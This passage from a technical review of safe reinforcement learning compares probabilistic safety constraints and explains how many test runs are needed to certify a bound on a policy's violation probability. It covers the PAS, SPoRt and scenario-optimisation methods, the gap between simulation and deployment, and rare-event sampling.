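The survey's seven formulations include neither CVaR nor Singh and Easwaran's limit on the probability of a high total cost. But Singh and Easwaran's inequality can express the survey's requirements on individual runs. Setting ε = 0 requires every run's total cost to stay within α. Setting α = 0, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe state, limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. No choice of α and ε makes the inequality a limit on average cost.

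### How much reward a direct limit can gain

A designer who wants at most a fraction ε of runs to leave a safe set can limit that probability directly or use the union bound and limit the average number of unsafe steps to ε. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rewards these two approaches allow. If N is the number of unsafe steps in a run of H steps, then

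E[N] ≤ ε ⇒ P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ε ⇒ E[N] ≤ εH

The second implication holds because an unsafe run has at most H unsafe steps. Policy B shows that the implication can't be strengthened, since 1% of the policy's runs are unsafe and it averages exactly 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 unsafe steps per run.

The direct limit accepts every policy that the strict budget E[N] ≤ ε accepts, so its best reward is at least as high. Chen and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gain:

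R_budget ≤ R_direct ≤ R_budget + λ ε (H − 1) / H

R_budget and R_direct are the best rewards under the strict budget and the direct limit, respectively. λ, the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the strict budget, is the rate at which the best reward rises as the allowed share of unsafe steps increases. The proof loosens the budget from E[N] ≤ ε to E[N] ≤ εH. Each further increase in the allowance adds no more reward than the one before, so the initial rate λ limits the total gain.

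The delivery robot from earlier earns a reward of 10 on the short route, which has 40 unsafe steps, and 6 on the long route, which is safe. With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the strict budget lets it take the short route on only 0.025% of runs, for an average reward of 6.001. The direct limit lets it take the short route on 1% of runs, for an average reward of 6.04. Here λ is 4 / 0.04 = 100, so the upper bound is about 7.0. The direct limit therefore earns about 0.04 more than the strict budget, although the bound allows a gain of about 1.0.

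The theorem assumes that the agent can represent every policy. Chen and colleagues state that it holds approximately for large enough neural networks. A smaller ε doesn't necessarily shrink the gap, because λ can grow as the requirement becomes stricter.

To train for the direct limit, the paper derives a formula for how the probability of a safe run changes with the policy. The simplest version learns about safety only from runs in which every step was safe. An improved version replaces the rest of the run with an estimated probability of staying safe, so the steps before a violation also contribute.

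In one experiment, a simulated spacecraft has to land without its speed ever reaching 0.9. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 200 landings. Speed stayed below the limit in 84.3% of landings for policies trained without a constraint, 89.0% with a cumulative constraint, and 93.3% and 95.3% with the two versions of the direct method. The improved version earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained policy.

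The safety level was 95% for both types of constraint. If the cumulative constraint required only 95% of steps to be safe on average, it was far looser than the budget in the theorem, and the difference in safety could come from the level rather than the type of constraint.

They also tested two Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs per method:

| Method | Point robot, goal: reward | Safety | Car, goal: reward | Safety |
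|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.8 | 80.6% | 17.7 | 79.9% |
| Cumulative constraint | 5.6 | 89.4% | 7.9 | 89.4% |
| Direct limit | 6.8 | 94.3% | 14.6 | 99.1% |

The direct limit did better on both reward and safety. For the car, the cumulative method's safety has a spread of 29.8 percentage points. One complete failure among the ten training runs, with the other nine at about 99%, would produce that spread, and the single failure would then explain the whole difference in safety.

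### A good requirement can be a poor training signal

A year later, on a different set of tasks, the direct limit earned much less reward than a cumulative constraint. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the direct limit's training signal depends on the whole run, so it varies greatly between runs. A cumulative constraint gives a steadier signal but expresses a different requirement.

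Their compromise rewards the agent for short windows of consecutive safe steps. A window of one step gives the cumulative constraint, and a window as long as the run gives the direct limit. A run is safe exactly when all its windows are, so the union bound also applies to windows. If the average number of unsafe windows per run is at most ε, at most a fraction ε of runs are unsafe.

Chen and Paternain tested windows of six steps on six tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, another suite of simulated robots, with a horizon of 200 steps. All three methods adjusted their multipliers using the same target, that 95% of runs be entirely safe. The table gives the reward, followed by the share of safe runs:

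| Task | Cumulative | Six-step windows | Direct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 374, 60% | 380, 87% | 3.1, 61% |
| Ball, circle | 103, 63% | 143, 84% | 18, 81% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93, 66% | 1.48, 80% | −0.66, 76% |
| Car, run | 241, 56% | 230, 88% | 71, 87% |
| Car, circle | 55, 75% | 64, 82% | 27, 96% |
| Car, reach | 1.18, 89% | 1.69, 88% | 0.01, 97% |

The six-step version beat the cumulative one on both reward and safety in four tasks. Only the direct limit reached the 95% target, and it did so on two tasks, with little reward.

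These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best policy under each constraint, not the one that training finds. They suggest that a designer can state a requirement as a probability, train with a steadier signal, and then test the trained policy against the original requirement.

### Facts that decide the choice

Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a formulation by the level of safety the problem requires, and note that stricter formulations usually reduce reward. The three policies show that the kind of harm also matters to this choice.

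The average is the right measure when harm adds up across runs, as joint wear does, and one party bears all of it. An owner whose only expense is replacement joints should choose policy C.

The probability of exceeding a cost threshold is a suitable summary when harm begins at a known cost and gets little worse above it. If a fragile parcel breaks once the cost of a run exceeds 20, policy A never breaks one and policy C breaks one in ten. A run with a cost of 1,000 is no worse than one with a cost of 25, because the parcel breaks in both.

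CVaR is more informative if harm keeps growing beyond the threshold and one bad run could ruin the operator. It requires costs that are proportional to harm, while a violation probability only requires the tester to know which runs exceed α. If the harm in policy B's bad runs is 10,000 but is recorded as 1,000, the calculated CVaR at q = 5% is 200 when it should be 2,000, but the violation probability is still 1%. A simulator that ends a run at the first collision can cause this kind of error by leaving out any harm that would have followed.

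The fraction q should be no larger than the share of runs that could cause ruin. A larger q includes harmless runs in the average, which is why the worst half of policy B's runs averages only 20.

Bounding the probability of incurring any cost is appropriate when every violation is unacceptable and all are about equally bad. By this measure policy B is the safest of the three, even though it has the worst accidents. That ranking makes sense only if a single unsafe step is as harmful as 1,000.

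A designer who can't put harm on a reliable scale can still limit severity by using two thresholds, for example

P(V_unsafe > 20) ≤ 0.01 and P(V_unsafe > 500) ≤ 0.0001

Policy A meets both limits, policy B meets only the first, and policy C fails the first. The designer only has to decide which runs count as bad and which count as disastrous. A tester can check both limits on the same runs, although checking the second takes many more runs than checking the first.

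## How many test runs support a stated probability

To certify with confidence 0.99999 that at most 1% of runs have a cumulative cost above 20, a tester needs about 1,150 runs without a violation. Certifying with the same confidence that at most 0.01% of runs have a cumulative cost above 500 takes about 115,000 such runs. Both numbers come from the binomial test, the simplest way to turn a count of violations into a bound on their probability.

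### The binomial test

Suppose a tester fixes a policy and a threshold, draws N independent runs, and finds no violation. If the true violation probability were ε, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)^N. The test certifies the value of ε at which this chance equals β:

ε = 1 − β^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/β) / N

| Violation probability to certify | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99.999% confidence |
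|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 11,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 115,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 11.5 million |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.999%, by reducing β from 5% to 0.001%, takes only just under four times as many runs, while reducing ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

If k of the N runs violate the threshold, the tester looks for the ε that would make k or fewer violations this unlikely:

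Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With 100 violations in 10,000 runs and β = 0.00001, the certified ε is 0.0149, about 1.5 times the observed violation rate of 0.01.

This test requires only that the policy stays fixed throughout and that the runs are independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. The size of the state space and the structure of the neural network make no difference.

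### How PAS works

PAS, the verification method of Singh and Easwaran, also starts from sampled runs, but it fits a region of states to them as well:

1. Run the policy N times in the simulator and compute the unsafe value of each run.
2. Remove the k runs whose unsafe value exceeds α.
3. Take a linear function of the state, B(s) = w · s + b, and start with a region B(s) ≥ 0 that contains the starting states.
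4. In the remaining runs, look for steps that lead from inside the region to outside it. Find the next state that lies furthest outside and adjust w and b to raise B there. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
5. Compute ε from N, k and β:

ε = (1/N) [ k + ln(1/β) + √( ln²(1/β) + 2k ln(1/β) ) ]

If the result is more than 1, ε is set to 1. The claim is then that, with confidence at least 1 − β, a new run has an unsafe value of at most α with probability at least 1 − ε. One equation in the paper reverses the inner inequality, giving an upper bound on the probability of safe behaviour instead of a lower bound. The problem statement and the preceding equation have the correct direction.

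At β = 0.00001 and N = 10,000, the formula gives 0.0023 for k = 0, compared with 0.00115 from the binomial test, and 0.0161 for k = 100, compared with 0.0149. When there are no violations, the formula always requires twice as many runs as the binomial test, so certifying a violation probability of one in a million takes about 23 million runs instead of 11.5 million.

The closer a policy's violation rate is to ε, the more runs it takes to certify. For ε = 0.01, this formula requires about 2,300 runs for a policy that never violates the threshold. A policy that violates it in 0.5% of runs typically needs about 9,200, and one that violates it in 0.9% needs about 230,000, because the test has to distinguish 0.9% from 1%.

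### Three environments and six policies

Singh and Easwaran tested PAS on the navigation task with the elliptical hazard, on driving a car up a hill (mountain car), and on balancing a pole on a cart (cartpole). They used PPO to train two policies for each task, and called the one with less training "unsafe" and the other "safe". The training lengths were 100,000 and 500,000 steps for navigation, 1 million and 5 million for mountain car, and 300,000 and 1 million for cartpole. The reward for every task included a penalty for entering the hazard.

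The table gives their results for α = 20, N = 10,000 and β = 0.00001, averaged over five samples of runs. The last column is the number of violating runs that the formula implies:

| Task and policy | Certified probability of safe behaviour | Sampled states in both the region and the hazard | Implied violating runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, unsafe | 0.333 | 54,641 | 6,280 |
| Navigation, safe | 0.997 | 2,431 | 4 |
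| Mountain car, unsafe | 0.303 | 11,218 | 6,570 |
| Mountain car, safe | 0.824 | 9,433 | 1,560 |
| Cartpole, unsafe | 0.141 | 16,287 | 8,150 |
| Cartpole, safe | 0.984 | 783 | 100 |

The paper's text gives 0.987 for the safe cartpole policy, which would imply about 75 violating runs. The count of 4 for navigation is also approximate, since any count from 2 to 6 would give a probability that rounds to 0.997.

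Better-trained policies got higher certified probabilities on all three tasks, as expected, but the "safe" mountain car policy exceeded the threshold on roughly one run in six. A threshold of 20 permits two early steps in the hazard in navigation and four in cartpole, because each step incurs a cost of 10 in navigation and 5 in cartpole.

Singh and Easwaran observe that the certified probability hardly changes beyond 5,000 runs. This is true on a scale from 0 to 1 but could mislead a user who wants a small ε. For a policy with no violations in the test runs, going from 5,000 to 10,000 runs raises the certified probability only from 0.9954 to 0.9977, but it halves the certified violation probability from 0.0046 to 0.0023.

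In a further experiment on the navigation task, they set k lower than the true number of violating runs. With k = 100, the formula gave the undertrained policy a high probability of safe behaviour at every threshold from 15 to 30. As k rose to the true count, the probability fell at every threshold, to about 0.72 for α = 30. They state that the probabilities calculated with too small a k are incorrect, so the experiment mainly shows how much a tester can overestimate safety by leaving out violations. With k = 100, the formula gives 0.984 for a policy that violates a threshold of 20 on more than 60% of its runs.

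Singh and Easwaran report 6,000 violating runs out of 10,000 for α = 30, which can't be right. Only 40% of the sampled runs would then be safe, so no valid method could certify a safety probability of 0.72. The formula gives 0.72 for about 2,550 violating runs.

### What the scenario theorem requires

PAS's guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, a method that chooses a design using sampled cases and bounds how often the design will fail in new ones. The theorem is from Campi and Garatti (2010), *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*.

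In their example, they look for the narrowest strip around a cubic polynomial that contains all of 2,000 data points, with each point acting as one constraint. The strip is 6.08 wide, and the theorem guarantees that a new point falls outside it with probability at most 1.7%. When they drop 90 points that make the strip wide, the width shrinks to 2.06 and the bound rises to 9.7%. Only 4.5% of the sample lies outside the narrower strip. The bound is higher than 4.5% partly because they require very high confidence, and partly because they fitted the strip to the same points they use to judge it.

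The theorem accounts for this fitting. If the design has m adjustable parameters and the user removes k constraints, the violation probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

C(k + m − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + m − 1

With m = 1, this is exactly the binomial test. Each additional parameter gives the user more freedom to fit the sample and raises the smallest ε that the theorem can support.

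PAS does not meet the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the designs satisfying any single constraint form a convex set, so that a design halfway between two acceptable ones is also acceptable. In PAS the design is the region, and the constraint limits the cost that a run incurs inside it. Suppose a cartpole run spends three steps too far to the left and three too far to the right, at a cost of 5 each without discounting. The region B(s) = s, where s is the cart's position, contains only the right-hand side, so the run incurs a cost of 15 there, which is within the limit of α = 20. The region B(s) = −s contains only the left-hand side, where the cost is also 15. Halfway between them is B(s) = 0, which contains every position. The full cost of 30 exceeds the limit, so the constraint isn't convex.

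The final design must also violate every constraint that the user removed. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) also stresses that the theorem does not permit arbitrary removal. For PAS, each removed run must still have a cost above α inside the final region, so a region that kept out of the hazard would break the condition.

The theorem also assumes that k is fixed in advance, but PAS counts k from the sample. Campi and Garatti allow several values of k if their β values add up to the total accepted risk. Dividing β = 0.00001 equally among all 10,000 possible values of k would raise PAS's result for k = 100 from 0.0161 to 0.0188.

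Even if PAS met these conditions, the theorem would not support all its numbers. Singh and Easwaran say their formula assumes at most five parameters, the number they use for navigation. With five parameters and no violations, the theorem gives about 0.0021, so PAS's 0.0023 is conservative. But with 100 violations, the theorem gives 0.0191, so PAS's 0.0161 is too low.

### Why the number is still valid

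PAS's bound on ε holds for a simpler reason. If a policy has violation probability ε, the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for counts that fall well below their average, gives

P(k or fewer violations in N runs) ≤ exp( −(Nε − k)² / (2Nε) )

Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for ε gives PAS's formula. The formula is therefore a slightly cautious version of the binomial test, in which k can come from the sample. The resulting bound is false only if the sample contains unusually few violations, which happens with probability at most β.

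The same argument covers the fitted region. Costs are never negative, so the cost a run accumulates inside a region can't exceed the run's total cost. If at most 1.61% of runs have a total cost above α, then at most 1.61% exceed α inside the region. This is true for any region, convex or not, regardless of the number of parameters or how the tester chose the region.

The barrier region therefore adds nothing to the certified probability. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses the binomial test without fitting a region and gets slightly better bounds from the same number of runs.

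### What a barrier region could add

A barrier certificate for a known model defines a region that excludes the unsafe states, and proves that no run leaves it. PAS guarantees neither property for its region. Its conditions don't involve the hazard, and a region covering the entire state space would satisfy them. The table shows hundreds or thousands of sampled states in both the region and the hazard. PAS also checks only the steps in the sampled runs, so a new run may leave the region.

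Singh and Easwaran suggest that the guarantee applies to any trajectory within the region. The test doesn't support this for runs that start in the region, because every test run began from the usual starting states. A robot placed in the middle of the hazard may exceed the threshold before it can get out, even if it almost never goes there on its own.

A region becomes much more useful when the dynamics are known. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume that an engineer can write down the next state as a function of the current state and a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, whose distribution is unknown. They sample disturbances and look for a barrier function that satisfies its condition at every state for each sampled disturbance. Such a function can give a bound for each starting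 state, whereas a binomial test gives only an average over starting states. For example, if every state in the region has at most a 0.0001 chance of leading out of it in one step, a run of 100 steps that starts anywhere in the region leaves it with probability at most 1%.

Known dynamics can also extend a guarantee beyond the length of the test runs, which test runs alone can't do. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, first compute a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. They then use sampled disturbances to certify that the system reaches this set safely within a fixed time with high probability, after which it stays safe forever.

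### Paired upper and lower bounds

Prashant and Easwaran first use a neural network to compress the images the agent sees into a few variables. They then extend PAS by fitting two regions, one strict and one lenient, each with its own bound on the violation probability. States between the two regions are "tentatively unsafe", and the agent then practises from starting states likely to lead to them.

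They tested this on cartpole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with 1,000 runs and a confidence of 0.999. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the violation probability:

| | Ant | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| After extra training on tentatively unsafe states | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| After the same amount of extra ordinary training | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

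A lower bound on the violation probability can show that a policy fails a requirement. A valid lower bound of 0.10 rules out ε = 0.01, whereas an upper bound of 0.15 alone would leave open whether more runs could certify the policy.

The widths of these intervals are odd, though. With 1,000 runs, a binomial interval at this confidence is at most about 0.10 wide, so most of the initial gap of 0.30 for Ant must come from how the regions are built. The final interval for cartpole is 0.05 wide, narrower than the roughly 0.06 the binomial test would give for violation rates in that range.

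The formula looks too optimistic as printed. For a region with two parameters and no violations in 1,000 runs, it gives ε = 0.0047, while the binomial test gives 0.0069. A policy that violates the constraint in 0.5% of runs has a 0.67% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a violation, so the formula would certify a false bound for it nearly seven times as often as the permitted 0.1%. The improvement from extra training may still be real, but the exact bounds need checking against a binomial test on new runs.

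### Testing on fresh samples

A tester can avoid the complications of fitting by using new runs after making all choices. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build training around such tests. They train a policy on a set of scenarios, each a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and then test it on freshly drawn ones. If the policy breaks a constraint or earns too little reward in any of these, they add the failed scenarios to the training set, train further, and restart the test from zero. Once a policy passes, they enlarge the range of starting states and repeat.

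One study requires a violation probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence. By the binomial test, 459 scenarios without a violation are enough. For cartpole and a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, the final ranges of starting states were 6.14 and 224.04 times as large as the ranges certified mathematically from a simplified model. If these factors refer to volume, both final ranges are on average only about 57% wider in each dimension, because the increases in each dimension multiply.

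Curcio and colleagues also trained policies for both systems with four conventional methods, and these eight policies violated the constraints in 2.55% to 54.05% of scenarios. The new policies had no violations in their tests, but the procedure returns only policies that pass, so the comparison between training methods is not quite equal.

Repeated testing also weakens the stated confidence. Suppose ten successive policies each violate the constraints in slightly more than 1% of scenarios. Each has almost a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%. Curcio and colleagues apply the 99% confidence only to the last test. A stricter test would fix this with only about twice as many scenarios. Requiring 917 scenarios without a violation, instead of 459, lowers the chance of wrongly passing to 0.01% per attempt, which keeps the total below 1% for up to 100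 attempts.

The same correction applies when someone tests 20 policies and reports the one with the fewest violations. Dividing β by 20 keeps the claim valid. This doubles the number of runs without a violation needed at 95% confidence, but increases it by only about a quarter at 99.999%.

### A bound known before training

Every test so far requires running the new policy, which may be dangerous on a real machine. SPoRt gives a bound in advance by keeping the new policy close to one that has already passed a test. If the new policy is never more than ω times as likely as the old one to choose any action in any state, then

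ε_new ≤ ε_old × ω^T

where T is the number of steps in a run. The probability of a trajectory is a product with one action probability for each step, and the new policy can raise each of these by a factor of at most ω. Any set of trajectories, including the set of all violations, can therefore become at most ω^T times as likely.

Cloete and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in time without touching a hazard. They used about 10,000 runs of the old policy to certify ε = 0.009, with β = 0.0000001. They then trained new policies to reach the goal faster, with runs of at most 21 steps. At ω = 1.12, the advance bound was about 0.1, and the robot reached the goal 2.1% sooner on average. At ω = 1.25, the bound was about 1, which is too high to be informative.

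After training, they ran 1,000 tests at each value of ω. The bounds from these tests stayed near 0.025 for ω from 1 to 1.25. For policies trained within the limit on ω, the bounds were still near 0.025 at ω = 100, where the robot was 14.3% faster. The advance bound was therefore extremely conservative for these policies. But at ω = 1 the new policy is identical to the old one, so the difference between 0.009 and 0.025 comes from the number of test runs.

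The advance bound is impractical for long runs. Over 1,000 steps, ω would have to be at most 1.0007 to keep the bound from more than doubling. An advance bound seems most useful for deciding whether a slightly changed policy may be tested on a real machine. After that, a direct test gives a better estimate.

The certificates in these papers concern different tasks and definitions of a violation, but the number of runs sets a minimum that no test based only on counting can go below:

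| Certificate | Runs | Confidence | Certified ε | Lowest ε possible with that many clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Easwaran, safe navigation policy | 10,000 | 0.99999 | 0.003 | 0.0012 |
| Prashant and Easwaran, Ant after extra training | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.18 | 0.0069 |
| Curcio and colleagues, final policies | at least 459 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 (with 459 runs) |
| Cloete and colleagues, old policy | about 10,000 | 0.9999999 | 0.009 | 0.0016 |

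### When deployment differs from the simulator

Each of these bounds applies to the distribution that produced the test runs. If the runs came from a simulator, ε is the violation probability in the simulator, and a higher confidence level makes the tester more certain only about the simulator.

Suppose a delivery robot passes a simulated test with ε = 0.001, but 2% of real deliveries involve a wet floor, which the simulator never generates. If the robot exceeds the threshold on every wet-floor delivery, the real violation probability can be as high as 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Ten million more simulated runs would reduce only the 0.001 term.

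Small simulator errors at every step can also compound. SPoRt's theorem covers this case because it allows the environment to change as well as the policy. If no real transition is more than 1.01 times as likely as in the simulator, the bound grows by a factor of up to 1.01^T over T steps, which is 1.23 for 21 steps but about 21,000 for 1,000 steps. If a transition is possible in reality but has zero probability in the simulator, no finite factor is large enough.

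Curcio and colleagues' first cartpole policy passed the test in simulation but could not stabilise the real machine. A version trained and tested with random noise in its observations and actions did stabilise it, and the policies from the end of training worked better. The researchers suggest using the size of the verified range of starting states as a sign that a policy is ready for deployment. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the evidence for it comes from only two machines.

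A mathematical proof has the same limitation. Curcio and colleagues also tested a controller they had certified from the simplified model. In the drone manufacturer's detailed simulator, it did about as well as the two learned controllers. On the real drone it was slower, and it failed when a large fan created wind.

Real test runs are the only direct way to avoid relying on assumptions about the simulator. About 300 runs without a violation are enough to support an upper bound of 1% on the violation probability at 95% confidence, provided the runs are representative. Three hundred deliveries on one dry afternoon are not independent draws from a year of deliveries, because they share the same weather and the same tyre condition.

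### Getting more from each run

When the violation probability is one in a million, nearly all test runs contain no violation. Rare-event sampling makes violations more common in the simulator and then corrects the probability estimate to account for this.

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from an altered distribution Q and weights each violating run τ by P(τ)/Q(τ), its probability under the true distribution P divided by its probability under Q. The average of these weights over all runs, counting zero for each run without a violation, estimates the true violation probability. The tester needs to know only the probabilities that were altered, because the others cancel in the ratio.

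Suppose a robot exceeds its threshold exactly when a sensor fails and the floor is wet, two independent events that each have a probability of 0.001. The violation probability is one in a million. If the tester raises both probabilities to 0.5, a quarter of the runs are violations, each with a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004. The average is 0.25 × 0.000004, which equals the true probability of one in a million. Estimating this to within about 10% takes around 300 runs, compared with 100 million using ordinary sampling.

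This works so well because the tester knew what causes the violations. Suppose the robot also exceeds the threshold on one in 100,000 runs in which nothing is wrong. The true violation probability is then about eleven in a million, but 300 altered runs would almost certainly include none of the extra violations, so the estimate would still be about one in a million.

A certificate has to allow for this. If w is the largest weight that any violating run can have, then

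P(violation) ≤ w × Q(violation)

If an engineer can prove that every violation requires both faults, w is 0.000004, and 300 runs are enough to certify a violation probability below two in a million. Without such a proof, a run with no faults might also be a violation. A run with no faults has a weight of about 4, so the tester needs even more runs than with ordinary sampling.

Another technique, splitting, divides a rare violation into more common stages. The tester saves the simulator's state whenever a run reaches a certain cost level, starts many new runs from the saved states, and records how many reach the next level. If there are six stages and a tenth of the runs complete each one, the violation probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 runs per stage estimate it to within about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 20 million runs for the same accuracy.

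A cumulative cost suits splitting because, unlike a "safe" or "unsafe" label for the whole run, it shows how close a run is to the threshold before it gets there. But with a cost of 10 per step in a hazard and α = 20, there are only two levels below a violation, and entering the hazard at all may be the rare event. The tester then needs a finer measure, such as the distance to the hazard. Splitting can also miss a route to a violation if none of the early runs take it, so its estimate does not replace a binomial bound when the cause of failure is unknown.
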